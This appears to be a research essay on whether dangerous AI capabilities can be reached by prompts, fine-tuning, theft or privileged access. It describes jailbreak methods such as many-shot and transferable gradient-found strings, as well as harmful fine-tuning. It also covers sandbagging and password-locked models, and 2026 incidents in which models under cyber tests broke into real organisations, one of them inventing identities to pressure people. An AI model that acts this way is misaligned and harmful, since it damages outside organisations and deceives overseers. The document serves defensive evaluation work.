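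If an attacker made ten independent attempts with prompts of this quality, the model with the 91.5% refusal rate would refuse all ten only 41% of the time (0.915^10). Sol would do so about 0.5% of the time. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these figures do not apply to ordinary requests.

The second test measures the effect of repeated attempts directly. Attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their strategy as it answers. OpenAI sets a budget of $n$ attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Repeating the test with different budgets shows how quickly the defence weakens as the number of attempts grows, without assuming that attempts are independent. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

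OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. Running Astra for one part of the automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, not counting the compute for the attacking models. The testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which customers cannot see. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Previously known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench.

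Four outside firms then tested the system through an interface that showed which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. The second criterion matters here because a prompt that gets past the refusals but makes the model less capable does not provide the capabilities of a fine-tuned copy.

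Even with the safeguards on, some requests got through to Astra without a jailbreak. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. When testing Sol, SecureBio had noted that the answers that get through vary in risk. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It therefore doesn't claim that Astra's dangerous abilities are beyond the reach of prompts.

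### What narrows the gap

Long prompts can change a model's behaviour in a way that resembles training. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that this has worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so it doesn't depend on one company's training method.

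The effect grows predictably with the number of examples. If $q$ is the probability of the harmful response, then $-\ln q$ falls roughly as a power of the number of examples $m$:

$$-\ln q = C\,m^{-\alpha}$$

With invented values of $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, one example gives a probability of 0.03%, 16 examples give 14% and 256 give 61%. A model that looks safe with short prompts may therefore be unsafe with long ones.

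*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples in a many-shot jailbreak prompt as implicit fine-tuning, which shifts the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Its proposed defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to counter the shift. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), which tested several model architectures at different context lengths, concludes that defences that work only on the input will not be enough.

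Examples in a prompt can't always replace training. Che and colleagues left many-shot attacks out of their main comparison because the attacks consistently failed on their models. Llama 3 accepts much shorter prompts than current products do, which may partly explain the failures. Examples may also be better at overcoming a model's refusals than at restoring knowledge it was trained to suppress.

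Attackers can also use one model's weights to find prompts that work on another. A gradient-guided search needs a model's weights, but it produces ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched on open models and found strings that also worked on closed products. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the search on that model directly, then publish a prompt that works for people who never had the weights.

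Developers can train against transferred strings once they know about them. Fixed tricks failed on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and old jailbreaks failed on Astra, which suggests that this training now works fairly well against known attacks. These results give less assurance about strings that someone has found on an open model and kept private.

### What keeps it open

A model converts each token of text into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Someone typing a prompt can supply only the embeddings of real tokens, while someone with the weights can supply any numbers, including combinations that match no text, or change the activations deeper inside the model. There may be no prompt that has the same effect as these changes.

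According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, attacks that optimise embeddings can make a model produce nearly arbitrary text, including knowledge it never had. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that the model had the knowledge, and an evaluator can infer little from it about what a customer could get from the model with text prompts.

The gap also depends on how the developer suppressed the knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) notes earlier reports that a standard gradient-guided prompt attack was ineffective against unlearning methods that scramble the model's internal representation of a topic. Other researchers then recovered some of the knowledge with a stronger prompt attack that uses a second model to guide the search, so part of the apparent gap had come from a weak search.

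*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that the optimised text used in the stronger attack may supply knowledge that the model lacked. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits of information. In one experiment, the researchers optimised a string on just seven questions, and adding it raised a base model's score on the whole biology test from 39.9% to 53.8%. The same may have happened in Che and colleagues' experiment, where the best prompt attack raised the original Llama model's score from 70% to 75% although that model had unlearned nothing.

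### A test for a particular model

A developer could measure the gap between prompting and weight changes for its own model by altering the weights of a copy and recording how much its score on a dangerous task rises. A separate team would then search for prompts that raise the unaltered model's score as much. The team should have a large budget, the model's gradients and the altered copy as a guide, because a real attacker without them may later find the same prompts through luck or persistence. But the prompts would have to be ordinary text that works through the public interface. The developer should test them with the production classifiers both on and off, to distinguish prompts that fail on the model itself from those that the classifiers block.

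To check whether the prompts were supplying the knowledge themselves, the team would also try them on a similar model trained without the hazardous material. If they raised that model's score by $g$, the developer would subtract $g$ from the prompt gain. The share of the tampering gain that prompts can reach would then be

$$\text{share reached} = \frac{S_{\text{prompt}} - S_{\text{before}} - g}{S_{\text{tampered}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

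Suppose a model scores 30% before any attack, 70% after tampering and 50% with the best prompt, and the same prompt adds 5 points to the comparison model's score. The share of the tampering gain that the prompt reaches is (50 − 30 − 5)/(70 − 30), or 37.5%.

The developer should repeat the calculation at increasing budgets, as OpenAI did with its multi-turn attackers. If the share approaches 100% with the classifiers on, customers can elicit the behaviour and the developer should treat it as a flaw in the product. If the share stays near zero while the budget grows a hundredfold, the developer has good reason to say that the behaviour needs access to the weights, at least until someone invents a new kind of prompt attack. A result in between would let the developer estimate how much effort an attacker needs and compare that with the number of tries it allows before closing an account.

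## Whether fine-tuning uncovers a capability or creates it

In the example above, tampering raised a model's score on a dangerous task from 30% to 70%. The model may have had the knowledge all along, and fine-tuning only removed whatever stopped the model from using it, or it may have learned the material from the attacker's fine-tuning data.

If the model had the knowledge before fine-tuning, the deployed model is hazardous, and customers need only the right prompt to get it out. The developer then needs strong safeguards on the product even if nobody steals the weights. If fine-tuning taught the model the knowledge, the hazard comes as much from the attacker's data and computing power as from the model. Someone with good enough data could probably teach another model of similar quality, so guarding this one would achieve less.

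*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but a little fine-tuning does, which are the hardest to classify.

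### Signs that the capability was already there

An evaluator can look first at how much training the gain took. Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, every one about a different fact. A model scores 25%, the same as guessing, and after fine-tuning on ten short examples it scores 65%. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.53$$

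The model now answers about 530 questions from knowledge. Ten short examples cannot have contained 530 unrelated facts, so most of those facts must already have been in the weights.

A smaller jump would be harder to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the biology test that Che and colleagues used. A few examples could teach a model that habit, which would raise its score by 21 points without teaching it any biology.

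A better test is to compare the suspect model with one that never had the knowledge. If both receive the same fine-tuning and the suspect model improves much faster, it probably already had some of the knowledge.

Evaluators can also test a fine-tuned model on subjects that the training data didn't cover. If fine-tuning on bacteria lets a model answer detailed questions about viruses, those answers cannot have come from the fine-tuning data. Evaluators should look for specific facts, because general skills such as following the format of a test also carry over to new subjects.

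### Two learning curves

In an early study of what fine-tuning does inside a model, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count letters in strings. In one experiment, they took a model that could already count the letter *a* and fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

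Many of the fine-tuned models seem to have kept the original ability beneath a thin added layer, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step), removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the original counting of *a*. The old ability did not always survive, though. At a higher learning rate, its traces in the model's internal activations weakened in some cases.

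They then tested small language models that write children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, then trained them to write twists again. The control had never been trained on stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one suppressed model and the control.

| Training steps | Model that had learned twists and then stopped | Control that had never seen twists |
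|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models start at 12%, so a test before fine-tuning could not have distinguished them. After 30 steps, the suppressed model reaches 56% and the control 31%. The control is still at 44% after 300 steps, so it apparently needs more than ten times as much training to reach 56%.

By 3,000 steps the difference has disappeared. An evaluator who fine-tuned each model for a long time and reported only the final score could not tell which had relearned an old skill and which had learned a new one.

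Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so any one could easily be off by ten points or more. The pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Jain and colleagues suppressed twists in six ways, and all six models wrote more twists than the control after both 30 and 300 steps. However, four of the six were already writing more twists than the control at the start, because the suppression had only partly worked.

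### Abilities hidden behind a password

For most models, nobody knows how much hidden ability fine-tuning should uncover. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could then use the password to measure each model's full ability, and compare that with how much fine-tuning recovered without it.

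On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries less information. Training on one subject also usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of a model's hidden ability, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The problem would get worse if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of any human demonstrator.

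An evaluator without good demonstrations can instead reward the model whenever it produces a correct solution. This recovered most of the performance on coding tasks, but it worked badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever solved a problem correctly, which left little to reward.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an adversarial version of the test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities on some tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were hiding abilities. It classified one of the five correctly when it could only prompt the models and inspect their internals, and two when it could also train them. Without training, it relied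 too heavily on transcripts and prompting, and it flagged all three honest models because of their distracting habits.

Training on one correct demonstration of the test task still restored the full performance of every model that was hiding an ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. A quick gain therefore suggests that an ability was easy to elicit, but it doesn't show that the model had been concealing it.

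Taylor and colleagues also analysed the models after the game and found that two other kinds of training did not bring out the hidden abilities. One used demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not underperforming, and the other trained the models to stop refusing. The first result fits an earlier finding by Greenblatt and colleagues that demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little. The second is a problem for helpful-only testing, because removing a model's refusals may not stop it from sandbagging.

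Both studies hid abilities with a fairly simple rule, and such models may be easier to unlock than ones whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch with a password took two to four times as much data to unlock as models given the password later. They did not test models that developers had designed to resist fine-tuning, such as "self-destructing" models. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including those from a practice game, and offer no statistical guarantee that training will always work. If an evaluator suspects that a developer is hiding an ability, a failed attempt to unlock it by fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

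### Models that never learned the material

Most attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model seem to hide it instead. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports an attack that recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge learned in pretraining, for every removal method tested. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the model from learning the knowledge in the first place.

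The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A first filter, which needed little computing power, flagged any training document with at least two of those terms. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything the first filter flagged, 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

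Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on general tests and much worse on hazardous biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

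This is a rough measure of how slowly a model of this size learns the subject when it starts with little knowledge of it. By contrast, most of Che and colleagues' unlearned models recovered much of their score after a single training step on harmless biology, so they had almost certainly kept the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same difference when they fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a form of the Representation Rerouting method that did best in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

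Running ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. Good data may be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to build, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous instructions. With a filtered model, much of the hazard therefore depends on who holds the data.

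Filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each one. This is Greenblatt and colleagues' French–English dictionary again, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the papers might gain little from the model. That seems right for looking up one fact, but a novice could gain more from a stronger model if it could combine facts from dozens of papers that the novice would struggle to understand.

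Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the facts in the prompt.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to current products. The models were small, had no training as chat assistants, and were evaluated only on multiple-choice and similar tests. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. Filtering also seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour.

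### When learning speed misleads

Models can learn at different speeds for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, using a two-billion-parameter model that had never trained on certain facts about 20 invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods to copies of the model, then taught each copy the same new facts.

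On a measure of how easily the facts could be extracted, one copy of the model scored 0.032 before the lesson and 0.257 after it, while another went from 0.112 to 0.326. The first copy, which looked safer at release, gained slightly more. Neither copy had any of these facts before the lesson, so the lesson could not have uncovered them.

The reason is visible in a formula for a single small training step. If $S$ is the model's score on the forbidden subject, $\eta$ the size of the step and $g$ the gradient of the attacker's training loss, the change in the score is approximately

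$$\Delta S \approx -\eta \, \langle \nabla S,\, g \rangle$$

The term in angle brackets measures how closely the directions of the two gradients match. The starting value of $S$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so two models can give identical answers at release and still learn at very different rates.

A control therefore has to resemble the suspect model in size, design and earlier training, or a difference between their curves may mean little. For a large commercial model, such a control could cost as much as the model. Comparing two smaller models, only one of them trained on filtered data, would cost less but give less direct evidence.

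Li and colleagues also propose a defence that slows a model's learning of a forbidden subject by weakening the internal pathways through which fine-tuning would change the model. If developers adopt such defences, slow learning during fine-tuning will no longer be good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Training on a guarded model's permitted answers

An attacker may also be able to get fine-tuning data from a guarded closed-weight model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) took open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed and fine-tuned them on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the fine-tuned models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

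They report the share of the performance gap that fine-tuning closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned model} - \text{original open model}}{\text{closed model} - \text{original open model}}$$

If the open model scored 1, the closed one 3 and the fine-tuned one 1.8, fine-tuning would have recovered 0.8 of the 2-point gap, or 40%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B actually recovered 38.8% of the gap between it and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

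The researchers call this elicitation, which implies that the open model already had the ability, but two of their comparisons suggest that fine-tuning taught it. When they trained open models on the models' own answers, the gain was small or negative. If the open model had only needed practice with the format, its own answers should have helped more. Training on chemistry textbooks also helped little, though the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level.

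The open model must have contributed something too, because the researchers had screened out the chemicals most useful for weapons. The closed model's answers probably improved the open model's general skill at writing chemical procedures, which it combined with more specific knowledge it already had. If so, the fine-tuning partly uncovered the dangerous capability and partly created it.

The subject of the training data mattered a great deal. In one set of experiments, training on harmless organic synthesis recovered 33.7% of the gap, while training on inorganic chemistry recovered 11.2%. The answers were similar in length and layout, so the open model was learning more than a style. Training directly on harmful answers recovered 50.9%, so the closed model's safeguards reduced the attacker's gain by about a third.

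Fine-tuning on answers from more capable closed models produced larger gains. Answers from Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the gap between the same Llama model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More data also helped, though on some tasks the gains stopped after about 500 examples. Stricter filtering was less effective than its refusal rate suggested. A system with strong classifiers refused 99.92% of the harmless synthesis questions, but fine-tuning on a different set of answers that it allowed still closed 49.0% of the gap between Llama and that system.

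These scores measure the quality of written instructions, as judged by another language model. On four of the tasks, the judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. One wrong solvent can ruin a synthesis, so 40% of the gap in scores may not correspond to 40% of the gap in what an attacker could make.

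Even so, the experiment complicates the idea of an unreachable capability, because an ordinary customer's access to the closed model was enough to make a different model more dangerous. The closed model never gave a forbidden answer, and nobody accessed or changed its weights.

### Reading an evaluation that used fine-tuning, or one that didn't

If a developer reports that a model became dangerous after fine-tuning, the size and content of the training set matter as much as the final score. If a few dozen examples produced a large gain on questions they didn't answer, the deployed model should count as having the knowledge, and the developer should search hard for prompts that bring it out. If the gain took a large specialist dataset, readers need to know who could assemble one and whether the same data would improve other available models as much.

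Some evaluations combine the two effects. OpenAI first removed the refusals from gpt-oss and then trained it on specialist material, so its final biology scores reflect both capabilities the model already had and those it gained from the training. Comparing scores from several points during training with those of a control would help separate the two.

A low score without fine-tuning may be adequate for a closed model with well-guarded weights and no fine-tuning service, if the testers also looked hard for jailbreaks and signs of sandbagging. It is not adequate for an open-weight model. A developer who claims to have filtered out hazardous knowledge should also show how the model responds to fine-tuning, because a model that still contains the knowledge but doesn't reveal it in testing can get the same low score.

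Even thorough test results for an open-weight model can go out of date. Kaunismaa and colleagues advise developers of such models to account for improvements in closed models when they test before release. Their experiments all started from the same Llama weights, but how capable an attacker could make the model depended on which closed model was available to teach it.

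## Who can get past the restricted access

If only an altered or safeguard-free copy of a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a company, the public is protected as long as people who would misuse that copy can't get it. Security teams treat flaws that need privileged access as less serious because they assume few attackers will have it. For an AI model, that assumption holds only if few attackers can steal the model and few are among the customers who pay for fine-tuning, the vetted customers with fewer restrictions, and the developer's own staff. In 2026, restricted access also failed without any human attacker, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

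### Customers who pay for fine-tuning

Gomes's example of cheaply removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals comes from a 2023 experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a version that used ten training examples, all with harmless content. They gave the model a new identity, and it would then answer arbitrary harmful questions, including how to make weapons.

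Fine-tuning services were still easy to misuse in February 2025. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. On a standard set of harmful requests, none of them scored above 6% for harmful help before fine-tuning, and all scored over 80% afterwards. Google's service did not block harmful training data. OpenAI and Anthropic screened it, but the researchers got harmful examples past both filters.

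These scores measure willingness more than ability. A language model rated how specific and convincing each answer was, but those ratings don't show whether the instructions would work. One fine-tuned version of an open DeepSeek model scored over 93% even though the attack had wiped out its reasoning and made its answers much worse. Claude 3 Haiku was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a customer who unlocked it did not get Anthropic's most capable model.

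Fine-tuning still gave an attacker more than most jailbreaks did. Murphy and colleagues tried about a dozen jailbreaks, and most left more refusals in place than fine-tuning did. The strongest jailbreaks sometimes made the answers less useful in ways the automatic judge did not detect. Murphy and colleagues also thought the developers were barely trying to defend their services, since a simple filter on the fine-tuned models' outputs would have stopped the attacks used in the study. They knew of no defence that would reliably stop more sophisticated attacks.

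Developers that sell fine-tuning can filter the training data, test the finished model and moderate its answers. Egler and colleagues tried adding an auditing agent, a language model that investigates each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. The agent reads the training data, queries both the original and fine-tuned models, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers used OpenAI's service to carry out eight published attacks, all of which got past the existing checks. They also made five harmless fine-tuned models for comparison, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

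| What the agent could do | Attacks caught with no false alarms | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Also question both models and run tests tailored to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Use every tool, including a summary of all the data and a programming environment | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Read the data and question both models, with a lead agent reviewing ten separate audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |

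The best result, 56.2%, would be hard to use in a service with many honest customers. If a share $b$ of all jobs are attacks, and the agent flags a share $d$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the honest jobs, then

$$\text{share of flags that are attacks} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and ten of them are attacks. The agent flags about six of the attacks and about 100 honest jobs. A company could have staff review the 106 flagged jobs, but if it blocked them automatically, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for every attacker it stopped.

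The 1% figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. The true rate could easily be 5%, which would mean 500 wrongly flagged jobs in this example. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool caught only 6.2% of attacks, so its best result depends on how they treated a single audit. The two steadier set-ups in the table may be more useful in practice. Some alarms on harmless models were partly justified, because well-meant fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

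An attacker can also submit several jobs from different accounts. If each job had an independent 43.8% chance of escaping detection, at least one of three would get through 82% of the time. Real attackers might do better by choosing the kind of attack the agent is worst at spotting.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. It ended new sign-ups on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

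Even before the closure, OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for its best models. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both older than GPT-5, could be fine-tuned. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI justified the closure by saying that more advanced models need less fine-tuning. That reason is unrelated to safety, so OpenAI might reopen the service if demand returned.

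It was therefore wrong to call fine-tuned behaviour unreachable for the models that companies opened to customers between 2023 and 2025, though that is probably right for OpenAI's newest models. The 2025 tests don't show how well any service still on sale would resist attack today. A developer could find out by paying outsiders to attack its live service from ordinary-looking accounts, and could then publish how many of them got a harmful model and how long they kept access to it.

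### Thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it without going through a fine-tuning service's checks. METR pointed out in 2025 that the risk of theft makes training a powerful model harder to undo than selling or using it. A company can end the risks from those uses by withdrawing the model from its API or stopping its staff from using it, but the risk of theft remains as long as a copy exists. METR therefore wants companies to secure their weights before they build anything more powerful.

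In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels for model weights. A company at the lowest level can keep out amateurs, while one at the highest can withstand the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. A company that uses such a scale has to say which attackers it can stop.

The main protections OpenAI has described for Astra are encryption and tighter control over who can open the model's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Encryption protects a file in storage, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the protection also depends on who controls the servers and the keys.

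That control failed in part of OpenAI's research network in July 2026. Models under test there gained administrator rights over a group of servers and got access tokens for the service that stores the company's cloud secrets, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The models were trying to solve test problems, and their access did not necessarily extend to any weights, but the same rights would have been useful to an intruder seeking them.

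OpenAI's clean-up also suggests that keeping track of every copy is hard. It locked the weights of the research models involved, moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with this family of models had stopped. OpenAI then found one more version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

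A company that has never noticed a theft can't be sure that none has happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into three organisations during tests, and that the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. AI developers presumably watch their networks more closely, but OpenAI took days to link its own models to a break-in at another organisation.

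Attackers also may not care whose model they steal. In the first section's example, one company had a 0.002 chance of losing its weights in a year. If ten companies held equally dangerous models and each faced that chance independently, the probability that at least one lost its weights within five years would be about 10%.

Nobody outside these companies can confirm that thieves can't reach the weights. A company could offer better evidence by hiring people to try to steal a decoy file as large as the real weights, with some of them starting from an ordinary employee's access. It would need to report whether they got the file out and how long its staff took to notice.

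### Vetted customers

Developers lift the restrictions for some customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, then admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

Test results from a less restricted version can therefore describe capabilities that a few customers actually have. For example, Astra's results on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine show what it can do with Daybreak Blue access, and OpenAI notes that the default product is different. During the test, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. A vetted customer could presumably get similar help. The programme is meant to provide it, because defenders need to find such flaws before attackers do.

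Vetting can fail if an attacker poses as a defender, an employee of a vetted company misuses its account, or someone steals the account's credentials. Credential theft is a realistic worry. In the July incident, one of OpenAI's models found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in a single public dataset. Hugging Face users might also hold vetted accounts with AI developers.

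The chance of a leak rises quickly as a programme grows. If each vetted organisation had a 1% chance of losing control of its account in a year, independently of the others, a programme with 20 members would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. With 500 members, the chance would be over 99%. A developer that plans to expand access should expect leaks and prepare to detect them.

A leaked account is still much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can monitor and close the account. The harm an intruder could do depends on how quickly the developer notices the intrusion. Intrusions are easier to notice if each customer has told the developer what work it plans to do. For example, an attack on a power company from a hospital security team's account would look suspicious, because the team has little reason to carry one out.

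Customers admitted to restricted access can reach these capabilities. A developer that tests a less restricted version should state which customers can use it and report separate results for each kind of access. Outsiders could judge the vetting better if the developer also published how many organisations it had admitted, refused and suspended, and the results of trial applications from people posing as defenders.

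### The developer's own staff

An AI developer's employees can often use a model months before the public, and sometimes without its safeguards. METR warned that staff might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. It thought society probably doesn't want a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.

OpenAI tightened its internal rules for Astra, requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It then restricted Astra's use for an initial period before offering it more widely inside the company as a coding agent. Monitors watch all work in which Astra uses tools and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI designed these monitors to catch a model that oversteps its instructions, so they may miss an employee who gives it harmful instructions.

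Staff who can use a version without safeguards can plainly get dangerous behaviour from it. Outsiders would need to know how many people have this access, whether somebody from another team reviews the logs, and whether an employee who reports misuse is safe from retaliation. METR recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers, partly so that the public could trust companies' accounts of what they do internally.

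### Models that broke out of tests

METR's 2025 warning also covered models that might act on unintended goals during training or internal use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that models in cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. OpenAI's first announcement, quoted by ITPro, described its models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The companies' later reports give more detail about what was switched off.

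| Model under test | Protections removed or reduced | What it did to outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Classifiers and monitoring | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Classifiers and monitoring | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got further into a security company's network |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Classifiers and monitoring | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped |
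| OpenAI's internal research model | Production cyber safeguards, system prompts, automatic review of actions, some refusals | Did most of the damage at Hugging Face |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Production cyber safeguards, system prompts, automatic review of actions, some refusals | Ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data |

Anthropic's models had kept their safety training, unlike helpful-only versions. Each had to find text hidden in a simulated network and was told it had no internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. For most of each run, the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

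The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Once the internal research model realised that its target was real, it stopped without being told to. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents can't show that newer models are safer.

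At OpenAI, the models had to break out of their isolation. They were looking for answers to their test problems and concluded that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

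OpenAI missed several chances to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed in May that a model had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to one of the cyber tests, but the people on call let it continue. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later. By 8 July models were on the internet again, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI recognised its models' part in the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

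Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to a news item reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. According to the same item, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

Anthropic and OpenAI both believe the safeguards on their public products would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI bases this on tests it ran after the incident, while Anthropic cites no test. If they are right, a customer could not have got the same behaviour from those products, and a security engineer would have been correct to call it unreachable, even though the models did break into organisations.

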